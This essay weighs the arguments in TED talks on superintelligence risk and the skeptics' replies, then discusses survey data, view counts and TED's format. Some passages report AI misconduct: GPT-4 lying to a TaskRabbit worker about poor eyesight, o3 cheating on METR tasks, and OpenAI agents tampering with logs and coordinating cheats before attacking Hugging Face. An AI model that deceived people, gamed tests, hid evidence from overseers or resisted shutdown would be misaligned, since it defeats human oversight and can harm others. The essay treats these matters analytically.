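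Harris also didn't answer a stronger reading of Ng's remark, that early work on AI safety might be wasted if nobody knows what the machines will be like, just as nobody can do much about crowding on Mars before anyone lives there. The alien analogy leaves this out, because people on Earth would learn nothing more about the aliens by waiting, whereas AI researchers can study weaker systems in the meantime. Many researchers seem to have held a similar view to Ng's. In the 2016 survey, 70 percent agreed that Russell's argument about misaligned goals pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

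That view has lost ground as AI has advanced. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

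Anyone who waits also assumes that the forecast date won't change. A researcher in 2016 who accepted the forecast of 2061 and allowed 20 years for safety work could have planned to begin in 2041. In the 2023 survey the forecast was 2047, which would move the start to 2027.

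## What did the skeptics answer?

A researcher who thought superintelligence was far off could still agree that it would be dangerous. Other skeptics denied the danger itself, including Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering. He gave a ten-minute talk at TED@IBM, an event that TED held with the company, and TED released it in February 2017, five months after Harris's. Booch's job included work on Watson, the AI system IBM was selling, so he had an interest in reassuring people. He also had decades of experience designing large software systems, which Bostrom and Harris lacked.

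### Booch and HAL

In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch said he had wanted to build a HAL ever since he saw *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and turns on its crew. He was working on something similar for NASA's planned mission to Mars, "but without the homicidal tendencies". A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars from Earth, so astronauts in trouble can't wait for Houston and need mission control on board. Booch wanted only "a simple brain" for this, one that gives the illusion of intelligence. He then argued that people needn't fear a superintelligence either.

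Booch's main reason was that engineers teach these systems instead of programming them. To make a legal assistant, he would teach it a body of law, including the mercy and justice that are part of it. He would trust the result at least as much as a well-trained person. Booch was right about the method, since today's language models do learn from what people have written. But a system taught this way also learns the faults in its examples. Amazon trained a recruiting program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down any that contained the word "women's". Bostrom had also proposed that machines should learn people's values, so the two men agreed more than Booch implied. Bostrom added that the machine must be motivated to act on those values, which Booch took for granted.

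Booch also misdescribed the argument he was answering. He told the audience that Bostrom expects machines to develop an "insatiable thirst for information" and eventually to discover that they have goals contrary to human needs. In Bostrom's TED talk, the machines have no such thirst. They get their goals from people, and one turns the planet into a computer only because that helps it solve a mathematical problem somebody gave it. Engineers could leave out a thirst for information, but if the danger comes from pursuing almost any goal too effectively, they have to do something about the goals.

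Booch made a stronger argument when he said that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL threatened the crew only because it controlled the whole ship. Booch argued that a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world, and that nobody is building machines that direct the tides or command "capricious, chaotic humans". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone would lead to extinction. But a machine can pay people to do what it can't do itself. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to another critic, pointed out that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers or hire someone through the errand site TaskRabbit. Six years later, in a safety test, GPT-4 had a researcher's help in asking a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When he asked whether it was a robot,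 it told him it had poor eyesight, and he solved the puzzle.

Booch added that a superintelligence would have to compete with human economies for resources. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, perhaps because people own the power stations and chip factories. But owners usually sell to the highest bidder. If a household will pay 30 cents for a unit of electricity and a machine can earn a dollar with it, the machine can outbid the household. Booch needed to explain why people would win this competition, because losing it is one of the outcomes Bostrom and Harris feared.

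"We can always unplug them," Booch concluded, after joking that nobody should tell Siri. That plan goes badly in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he loved. Two astronauts go where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect it, but it reads their lips, which Booch had listed among the things computers could already do. HAL kills four of the five people on board before the survivor shuts it down.

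Booch's calm also depended on his belief that AGI was a long way off. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, he discussed this with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, who published their exchange in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*. Booch thought AGI would take "a few generations". If it arrived within one, he said, he would be delighted as a computer scientist but also "frightened at how humanity would face" it. As Harris might have, he asked what power individuals would have in the shadow of the giant company that built it, and he thought governments were far from able to cope.

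### Russell replies to his colleagues

Booch had reminded his audience that people once feared cars, telephones and writing. Oren Etzioni made a similar comparison with the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book, Russell answered that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a reaction. He added that ignoring a danger can also mean losing the benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl accident. Rising construction costs were partly responsible for that slowdown, but the example is still a good answer to Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars.

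Russell found that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He replied that people can't do this to a superintelligence any more than they can beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The analogy is fair if the machine outmatches people at staying switched on by as much as AlphaGo does at Go. It doesn't apply to a weaker system, which people can switch off if they notice the problem and can manage without the system.

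He also replied to Kevin Kelly, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless idea because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory for strings of digits than people do, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could say that people are smarter than chimpanzees. He said this would be "cold comfort to the chimpanzees".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell gave his usual answer, that a machine will protect itself to achieve whatever objective it has. In an online discussion with Russell that autumn, LeCun pointed out that the coffee robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that only incompetent engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards,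 or without a way to add more later.

LeCun was right that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown after finishing an errand, and Google DeepMind's Gemini model later accepted shutdown once its maths was done. But some jobs, such as running a company, are never finished. Adding safeguards later also requires engineers to notice what is going wrong, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs that engineers would have used to notice it.

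Rodney Brooks thought the scenario was incoherent, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell's answer, which also works against Pinker, is that the program could understand those problems and still ignore them if its goal left them out. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it cheated on METR's tasks although it could tell that users wouldn't want it to.

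Russell was less careful in answering a 2016 report by AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compared its writers to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no evidence, so he was entitled to reject the claim. But he then suggested that the writers were uniting to defend their field from attack, which was the same kind of guess about motives that skeptics had been making about people like him.

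### The idea that eats smart people

The funniest of them was Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, who spoke at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016. Cegłowski (2016), in *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, began by reducing Bostrom's argument to six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. They arise from ordinary physics.
3. Many other minds are possible, some perhaps far smarter than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
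5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

Together, these premises lead only to a very clever machine, not to the disaster Cegłowski said they imply, because, like Harris's three assumptions, they give no reason why its goals would differ from ours. Cegłowski added that reason afterwards. MIRI also corrected his last premise, since Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every AI would pursue it.

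Cegłowski then gave reasons to think Bostrom is wrong about machines, and also made arguments about how believing him affects people.

Several of the skeptics' arguments about machines are mostly jokes, with the point that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. One is that Einstein couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Another is that the Australian army went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s, and the emus scattered and won. MIRI replied that people are easier to persuade than cats, and that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people fighting rats moved from clubs to traps and poison. The same happened with the emus in 1934, two years after the soldiers gave up, when hunters paid a bounty killed about 57,000 of them in six months.

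His argument from childhood is more serious. Intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world before they can do much, so he expected an AI to develop slowly as well. MIRI answered that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's health service deals with in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of almost 50,000 years in practice. It would learn only about treatments that doctors had already chosen to try, so this isn't the same as 50,000 years of research. But MIRI was right that machines can skip most of childhood, since language models learn from more text in a few months than anyone could read in a lifetime.

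Cegłowski also said that "AI alarmism" treats intelligence as a property of single minds, when most of it is spread across a civilisation. He argued that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would take centuries to make a chip. MIRI thought this was backwards, because software can be copied, and a rack of computers could hold whole villages of Einsteins who share every discovery immediately. Copying would give the stranded designers more collaborators but not a factory, and they would still have to mine their own copper. Cegłowski's objection therefore holds for a machine that has to build everything itself, but is much weaker for one that can use existing factories.

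The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft has since made a related proposal, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). He wants engineers to think of superintelligence as a system that includes people. He warned that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback to keep them stable. His proposal is advice about what to build, and it gives no reason to think that a separate machine would be harmless.

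One of Cegłowski's objections helps Bostrom's case. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so nobody is going to write a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-improvement. He mentioned Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software, where someone had just used a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. This is a reason to doubt the proposed solution, but not a reason to worry less about superintelligence. MIRI agreed that nobody should try to "solve ethics" in one go, and wanted researchers to work on machines with limited tasks instead.

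### What belief does to people

The rest of Cegłowski's talk was about the believers. He thought the idea flattered them because it gave a few clever programmers the job of saving the universe. He called it a religion for atheists, who get to build their god instead of praying to one, and complained of "an industry full of rich dudes who think they are Batman". He worried most about what he called AI cosplay. Bostrom's book lists the skills a machine would need to take over the world, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski thought believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the investment firm Y Combinator and later OpenAI.

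None of this shows that Bostrom is wrong, because an objection of this kind works equally well against true and false claims. MIRI asked what would have happened if Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind the high-yield wheat of the 1960s, had predicted that he would save a billion lives. He would have sounded like a megalomaniac.

But Cegłowski made another point that MIRI didn't fully answer. He borrowed it from Scott Alexander, who had noticed that he found crackpot histories as convincing as their rebuttals. For a listener like that, a convincing argument is weak evidence. Suppose she first gives a strange claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and clever people can convince her of 90 percent of true claims but also 60 percent of false ones. Being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 14 percent. If they could convince her of just 10 percent of false claims, it should rise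 to 50 percent. An audience watching a polished talk on an unfamiliar subject is probably closer to the first case. The remedy is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on eloquence, and there was very little of it in 2016.

Cegłowski also objected to multiplying huge numbers by tiny probabilities. By that method, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future people counts as saving a thousand lives, so almost any project can look urgent. This is a good reason to distrust some writing about the far future, but it doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, as many AI researchers do, because the lives of people alive today are then reason enough to act.

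Phil Torres gave the opposite advice in a Motherboard article defending Harris's TED talk, saying that people should distrust the feeling that the idea is absurd. He pointed out that people fear terrorists more than furniture, although falling furniture is more likely to kill them. The comparison shows that fear is a bad guide, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is more dangerous than it feels, because there are no counted deaths from superintelligence as there are from furniture.

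Torres did give a reason to expect the machine's goals to go wrong, which Harris had not. Harris regards the well-being of conscious creatures as the highest good. A machine with exactly that goal, Torres wrote, might replace humanity with a warehouse of brains living in a blissful simulation. The article was less reliable on timing. Torres wrote that 10 percent of surveyed experts thought superintelligence could arrive by 2022, but in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2022 was the median date for a 10 percent chance of *human-level* AI.

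Torres later became a fierce critic of the movement that grew up around these ideas but still thought superintelligence could be dangerous, and the two views are compatible.

### A dangerous distraction?

Booch called worrying about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from questions such as how to organise society when it needs less human labour. Cegłowski agreed that it was a distraction. He feared that people would use AI to exploit one another, or carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. Companies were already putting microphones in homes. He compared AI alarmists to the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would have been absurd for them to think only about that and forget that they were also making nuclear weapons.

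But those physicists did check whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Cegłowski himself called the concern legitimate. A few people did the calculation while the rest got on with other work, and nobody now thinks they wasted their time. They knew the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to settle the question, but nobody can do that for superintelligence, so more people spend longer on that risk.

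MIRI replied that attention to one danger of AI probably draws attention to the others. Both sides were guessing, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested the idea in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. That is fairly strong evidence against the objection as a claim about the public. The result applies less to a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one budget, because time or money spent on one problem isn't available for another.

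Skeptics still make the objection. An academic quoted by Fortune (2025) was far more concerned about discrimination by existing AI systems than about superhuman ones. In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested that researchers who expect a lot from current methods tend to join AI companies. That would explain why academics sound more doubtful. He thought people should prepare even if the companies' timetables were too optimistic.

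### The skeptics in 2026

The dispute became front-page news in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traced the alarm to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen was more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others.

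Two days after the resignation, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers to stop worrying about extinction by 2030. He believed AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. He also defended Coxon against smears and thought Coxon was worth hearing on what people inside the two companies believe. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, said the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is hard to reconcile with 2015, when the story came mostly from philosophers and physicists and most of the people dismissing it worked in AI.

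That autumn Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, but Pinker declined because he thought debates in person were a bad way to find the truth. Alexander (2026) agreed about debates in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, but called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable". In November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, again distinguished AI safety, meaning ordinary care with a technology, from AI doom. The distinction is useful, but it has become harder to apply because safety tests now look for the deception and resistance to shutdown that the four speakers warned about.

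Cal Newport goes furthest. He thinks "many, many key technical innovations" still stand between today's AI and superintelligence. One of his readers answered that the best models scored under 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Newport may be right that something is missing. But machines acquired several of the pieces that people listed as missing in 2016 or 2023 within a few years of those lists, so the number of missing pieces isn't a good guide to how long superintelligence will take.

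Some of the early objections now look weak for simpler reasons. Booch didn't fear an AI in the hands of a lone attacker, because training one takes far more resources than an individual has. That is still true, but companies now publish trained models that anyone can download. He was also sure that people would see dangerous systems coming, but OpenAI's agents spent days working together on their cheats before they attacked Hugging Face.

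Cegłowski's arguments have held up better. He said in 2016 that progress came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that nobody could open up a trained network and tweak it to make it smarter. Both claims remain largely true, although people now use AI to help train the next network. His doubts about single-minded machines also look reasonable, since language models talk and act as if they cared about many things at once.

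His warning about the believers has held up best. Fear of superintelligence helped inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders thought it better to build the technology themselves than to leave it to less careful people. Newport blames this attitude for the attack on Hugging Face. In his view, OpenAI gave ordinary AI agents dangerous abilities, removed restrictions and contained them poorly because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He admits that a planned share sale may also have played a part, and we can't tell from the episode which motive mattered more. The attack is also an awkward example for a skeptic because, although OpenAI may have been reckless, it didn't tell the agents to attack Hugging Face.

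## How many people watched, and did the talks change minds?

TED talks on both sides of this dispute drew large audiences. By January 2020, Harris's talk had about 5 million views, Bostrom's had 4.6 million, and Booch's reply had 2.9 million. Russell's and Tegmark's had each passed 1.4 million. These counts are good evidence that the subject interested people, but weaker evidence of how many watched a talk to the end and very weak evidence of how many changed their minds.

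### The counts

The January 2020 figures come from a website that showed TED talks with subtitles in two languages and took its data from TED. It stopped updating that month, so some of its counts may be a little older. Copies of TED's own pages have later figures for Tegmark's talk and Harris's. The copy for Harris's talk is of the Japanese page, *人間より優れた人工知能を作って制御を失わずにいることは可能か?* (Harris, 2016). The YouTube figures are rounded and come from Glasp, which doesn't show when it collected them.

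| Speaker | Plays | Where | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 5,024,015 | Copy of TED's data | By January 2020 |
| Bostrom | 4,632,705 | Copy of TED's data | By January 2020 |
| Booch | 2,866,438 | Copy of TED's data | By January 2020 |
| Russell | 1,465,832 | Copy of TED's data | By January 2020 |
| Tegmark | 1,409,007 | Copy of TED's data | By January 2020 |
| Harris | 6,197,515 | TED's page | May 2024 |
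| Tegmark | 1,663,696 | TED's page | June 2026 |
| Harris | About 3.7 million | TED's YouTube channel | By June 2026 |
| Bostrom | About 2.7 million | TED's YouTube channel | By June 2026 |

Adding the YouTube figures to TED's could count the same plays twice. Torgovnick May (2013) explained on TED's blog, in *The 20 most popular TED Talks, as of this moment*, that TED's most-watched list combined figures from TED.com, YouTube, iTunes, Hulu, downloads and players embedded in other sites. If the counter on each talk's page works the same way, Harris's 6.2 million already includes his YouTube plays.

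Researchers have treated the counts on TED's site and YouTube as separate measures. Sugimoto and Thelwall, in *Scholars on Soap Boxes*, collected both for each talk. The averages were about 517,000 and 99,000 plays per talk respectively, according to Foung and Kwan, who repeated part of the study about ten years later in *Science Communication through TED Talks*. These averages don't show whether TED's count includes YouTube plays, because the larger number could still contain the smaller one. TED also changed the label on its counter from "views" to "plays" between 2024 and 2026, and it may have changed what it counts at the same time.

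YouTube seems to matter much more to TED than it once did. It supplied 70 million of TED's first 500 million views, or 14 percent, according to Tubefilter's *TED Talks Gets 500 Million Views in 5 Years* (2011). The YouTube view count for Harris's talk is now more than half the count on TED's page.

A play is counted each time a person or an autoplay setting starts the video. Repeat viewings therefore add to the count, and thirty students watching on one classroom screen add only one play. If a fifth of Harris's 5 million plays were repeats and half of the remaining viewers left before the end, 2 million people would have seen the whole talk. Adding up the plays of different talks doesn't give the number of viewers either, since anyone who liked Harris's talk may well have watched Bostrom's next.

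Leaving early matters more for these talks than for a performance, because the speakers built their arguments in steps. Someone who stopped watching Bostrom's talk after ten minutes would have heard his example of an AI that makes people smile by putting electrodes in their faces, but not his proposal to build machines that learn what people value.

The talks were popular by TED's standards, but far less watched than its biggest hits. In January 2022, Ken Robinson's talk on schools and creativity was the most played, with 72.3 million plays, according to *25 Most Viewed TED Talks of All Time* (247sarah, 2022). The talk in 25th place had 19.2 million, about three times as many as Harris's talk had more than two years later. Most of the 25 are about everyday psychology, such as procrastination, stress and body language, and none is about AI.

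The average TED video is a fairer comparison. By vidIQ's figures for 1 November 2026, TED's YouTube channel had about 3.27 billion views across 5,876 videos, or roughly 556,000 each. Bostrom's talk had nearly five times that, and Harris's nearly seven times. A few very popular videos raise the average, so both talks exceed the typical video's views by an even larger factor. But many of the videos are recent and have had less time to accumulate views.

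### Why Harris and Bostrom drew more

In January 2020, Harris's and Bostrom's talks each had more than three times as many plays as Russell's or Tegmark's. Several explanations are plausible, but the counts can test only one of them reasonably well.

Unless TED changed its counting a great deal, the talks' different release dates explain little of the gap in plays. By January 2020, Bostrom's talk had been online for more than four and a half years and Tegmark's for only a year and a half. But by June 2026, after eight years online, Tegmark's still had only 1.66 million plays, about a third of what Bostrom's had in under five. Talks seem to get most of their plays early. Harris's averaged roughly 125,000 plays a month up to January 2020 and 23,000 a month from then until May 2024, even though ChatGPT was released in the second period.

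Fame is a more promising explanation. Harris and Bostrom were both best-selling authors, and Harris also had a popular podcast. Bostrom's earlier TED talk about the future of humanity, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (2005), had only 1.05 million plays by April 2024, less than a quarter as many as his 2015 talk, despite a decade's head start. His new fame could explain the difference, but a public preference for hearing about intelligent machines could explain it equally well. Tegmark's talk is harder to explain by fame, because his book *Life 3.0* was also a best-seller by the time he spoke.

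Being a scientist probably didn't reduce a talk's views, and Bostrom was an academic too. Scientific American's *The Impact of TED Talks* describes a 2013 study by Sugimoto, Thelwall and four colleagues that found little difference in views between TED talks by academics and those by other speakers.

The titles may have affected how many people watched. Bostrom and Harris asked alarming questions in theirs, while Russell offered "3 principles" and Tegmark promised to explain how to get "empowered". People may be more likely to click on a title about a danger than on one about a solution. Booch's talk counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since it was meant to reassure people and had almost twice as many plays as Russell's. But its title, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, also mentions fear, and worried people have an obvious reason to click on it. An explanation that fits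 both the frightening talks and the reassuring one is hard to test with five videos.

TED's own choices could also have produced the pattern. It decides which talks to put on its home page and in its newsletters, and Anderson picked Harris's as one of the most notable of 2016. YouTube's recommendations then tend to bring more viewers to videos that already have many. TED could measure a title's effect by randomly assigning visitors to see the same talk under one of two titles, but outsiders can't isolate that effect using only the public view counts.

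### From watching to believing

Sugimoto and Thelwall quote TED's mission statement, which expresses a belief in "the power of ideas to change attitudes, lives and ultimately, the world". They found no systematic public evaluation of whether the talks do this, so they used the measures of attention available to them, such as plays, comments and citations. Comments are a poor guide to agreement, because the talks that viewers liked less generated more discussion.

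A talk can attract a large audience without having much influence. In March 2015, at the same TED conference in Vancouver where Bostrom spoke, Bill Gates warned that the world wasn't ready for the next epidemic. His talk had 43.3 million plays by January 2022, according to 247sarah, but much of that audience watched in 2020, after Covid-19 had begun to spread. Most governments hadn't acted on his warning by then.

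Opinion polls can't measure the effect of a single talk either. Suppose each of the 5 million plays of Harris's talk by January 2020 came from a different American adult. Those viewers would make up 2 percent of the country's roughly 250 million adults. If the talk had persuaded a quarter of them, national opinion would have moved by half a percentage point. A poll of 2,000 people, such as GovAI's in June 2018, has a margin of error of about two points, which is too large to detect that change.

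Experiments are much better suited to testing whether the talks changed minds, and researchers have run a few on related material. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked Americans to name the most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, both before and after they read or watched a recent news item about the danger from AI. More of them named AI afterwards. The items were all current news, so they didn't include any of the four talks.

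That result may not mean the article changed minds, because people who have just read about AI will tend to think of it when asked about extinction, whether or not the article convinced them. The Observatory also found that among Americans who hadn't read anything beforehand, the share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023. During those months, GPT-4 came out and Tegmark's institute published its letter calling for a pause. When news moves opinion that fast, a study that follows viewers for months needs a comparison group who didn't watch.

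In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine-learning researchers a selection of eight introductory readings and talks, and asked how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. An essay by Russell ranked in the middle, and a lecture by Carlsmith was among the least popular.

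No TED talk was on the list. If the preference holds more widely, Russell's talk probably did better with AI researchers than Bostrom's or Harris's, although the general public watched it far less. But the sample was very small, at 28 people, and a high rating doesn't mean that a piece changed anyone's mind, because people who already agree with an argument will also rate it highly.

In a related project, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, mostly in conversations of up to an hour, and put some of the standard arguments to them. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates analysed the follow-up answers some months later. About half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 percent said it had led them to do anything new in their work. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. A 15-minute recorded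 talk would probably have less effect, because the speaker can't answer viewers' objections as they come up.

An inexpensive experiment would reveal more about whether the talks change minds than another million views would. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to watch either one of these talks or a TED talk on another subject, then question everyone a month later. If the true share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction were 20 percent among those who watched the AI talk and 12 percent among the rest, about 325 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

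Viewers' comments are weak evidence of whether the talks changed minds. Among 19 YouTube comments on Bostrom's talk, one viewer calls the subject the most important question for human existence and wonders why everyone is so calm. Another proposes letting Microsoft build the AI, because it will crash before it becomes too powerful. A third calls it "an absolutely amazing time to be alive", which is close to the cheerful response that Harris predicted. Two others, looking back, remark on how well the talk has aged or would like to hear an updated one. None of the commenters says the talk changed their mind. But commenters are a small and unusual part of an audience, and viewers who did change their minds may not have said so.

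### Careers

A talk could have mattered a great deal without moving public opinion, because so few people worked on the problem. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022. If one in every 100,000 of the 5 million plays of Harris's talk had led someone into that work, the talk would have accounted for 50 of those people, an eighth of the field. Neither an opinion poll nor a persuasion experiment with a few hundred volunteers would detect an effect this rare.

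It is very hard to establish whether the talks changed minds. The best-documented influence from this period came through Bostrom's book, before he gave his talk. Musk recommended the book in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. Both helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, after the talk appeared, but their interest in the subject clearly predated it. Harris has also credited the book with helping to draw him into the subject, so some of Bostrom's influence on the public probably came through Harris.

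Surveys of people who work on AI risk could help if they asked whether these talks led respondents to the field. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveys the effective altruism movement, from which many of those people have come, and asks where respondents first heard of the movement. One possible answer is a TED talk, but that answer is weak evidence about the influence of Bostrom or Harris, because the philosopher Peter Singer gave a TED talk about effective altruism itself in 2013. The question also doesn't measure why respondents chose a career in AI safety.

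A researcher who says that a TED talk started her career may be wrong about the cause. People who are already curious about AI are more likely to click on a talk about it, and also more likely to hear about the risk from Bostrom's book, a podcast or a friend. Without the talk, she might still have entered the field a year later. A useful survey would ask researchers what else they had read or heard by the time they saw the talk and what they had planned to do instead. It would also have to reach people who watched the same talk and went into other work, who are much harder to find.

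The 2013 study of academics at TED found that the talks made their work popular, but other scholars cited them no more often than before. Citations are only one measure of influence, and Bostrom and Russell cared more about starting research on a neglected problem than about being cited. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a talk with millions of plays changes what researchers do.

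## Did the TED format turn the arguments into slogans?

A common complaint about TED is that a short talk for a general audience keeps the memorable line and drops the premises, qualifications and opposing views. A small example is Bostrom's profile on TED's site, which quotes I. J. Good's sentence about the last invention without Good's condition that the machine be docile. Comparing the talks with the speakers' earlier writing can show whether whole arguments suffered in the same way. Bostrom had published a book, Harris an essay, and Russell and his colleagues a mathematical paper.

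### TED's critics

The best-known critics wrote before any of the four talks. In August 2012 the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked TED and its line of short books in *The Naked and the TED*, published in The New Republic. He wrote that TED's ideal is the "takeaway", which he called "the shrinkage of thought for people too busy to think". He argued that books become talks and talks become memes, until no nuance is left. He also thought that TED's speakers rarely express doubt, and that they treat political problems as technical ones. Morozov had spoken at a TED conference in 2009, and admitted that it had brought his work a much wider audience.

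A month earlier, Nathan Heller had written in The New Yorker that the TED talk is "a sentimental form". He thought most people seem to watch less for the information than for how the talks make them feel. The blog Public Noises (2012) quotes the passage. Mockingbird's *The Mighty Church of TED?* (2012) called Heller's article a "flattering portrait" of TED.

Benjamin Bratton, a professor of visual arts in San Diego, was much harsher in his TEDx talk *What's Wrong with TED Talks?* (Bratton, 2013). He described an astrophysicist friend who gave a lucid presentation to a potential donor. The donor wasn't inspired, declined to give money, and advised the scientist to be more like the journalist Malcolm Gladwell. Bratton said this meant taking something of value and coring it out "so that it can be swallowed without chewing". He suggested that TED really stands for "middlebrow megachurch infotainment".

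The transcript of Bratton's talk spread widely, especially after the Guardian reprinted it, according to L'Éveilleur, a site at the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec. When the radio station KPBS interviewed Bratton, the host brought up the megachurch line, which had itself become a slogan even though it came from an 11-minute argument against oversimplification.

Few critics seem to have made this complaint about the four talks on superintelligence. Oscar Schwartz came close in The Drift's *What Was the TED Talk?*, where he rewatched talks from TED2015, the conference where Bostrom spoke. Johnson (2022) reports in *TED Talks Are 'Inspiresting.' This Is Not a Compliment* that Schwartz discussed Bill Gates on pandemics, Monica Lewinsky on online bullying and a Google engineer on driverless cars, and concluded that their ideas had done little good. That is a different complaint, since a talk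 can represent an argument accurately and still change nothing.

Parts of the general criticism also fit these talks badly. Bratton said every TED speaker combines an epiphany with personal testimony, but Bostrom, Harris and Russell hardly mentioned their own lives. Bostrom also expressed doubt, telling the audience that nobody really knows when human-level AI will arrive.

### Three talks and three texts

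Harris wrote his essay *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015) in response to the Edge question about thinking machines, which Bostrom, Anderson and Pinker also answered. Nearly 200 people contributed, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The table lists one thing each speaker kept from the earlier text, one he dropped and one he distorted.

| Talk | Earlier text | Kept | Dropped | Distorted |
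|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | *Superintelligence* | High intelligence doesn't imply good goals | How rival AI projects might cooperate | How fast AI would pass human level |
| Harris, 2016 | His Edge essay | A machine could do 20,000 years of work in a week | Why the machine's goals might change | Whether a good superintelligence is possible |
| Russell, 2017 | "The Off-Switch Game" | Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept shutdown | Too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful | When a person is certain to benefit |

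Bostrom's talk kept the main arguments of his book. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015), then a researcher at Arizona State University, identified two theses as often misunderstood: that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that many final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. The talk presents both in plain words, with examples.

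In his talk, Bostrom left out nearly all of his book's discussion of politics. In its final chapters, the book argues that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and that rival AI projects should collaborate. On stage, he described the remaining work as a set of technical problems. Morozov would have expected this, but the TED format isn't the only cause, because the book doesn't cover politics in much depth either. Brundage found few concrete proposals in these chapters. For example, Bostrom doesn't explain how to get competing companies to buy shares in one another, which would give them less reason to race.

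Bostrom's talk distorts his book's argument about how fast machine intelligence would grow. In the book, the rate of growth equals the effort that goes into improving the machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. If both increase tenfold, the machine improves no faster than before. Bostrom took a fast or moderate rise to superintelligence very seriously, but wrote that a slow one, meaning decades or centuries, "cannot be excluded". The talk presents only a fast rise, as a train that passes human-level intelligence, or Humanville Station, without stopping. Bostrom also stopped hedging just where the argument needed it. He said "maybe eventually" about AI reaching the level of a mouse, and again about a chimpanzee, but dropped the "maybe" when he said it would reach the level of a village idiot and, moments later, that of Ed Witten.

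Listeners also didn't hear that well-informed people disagreed. Brundage gives three examples:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills. There is no single place to improve it, so one project is unlikely to leave the rest of the world behind.
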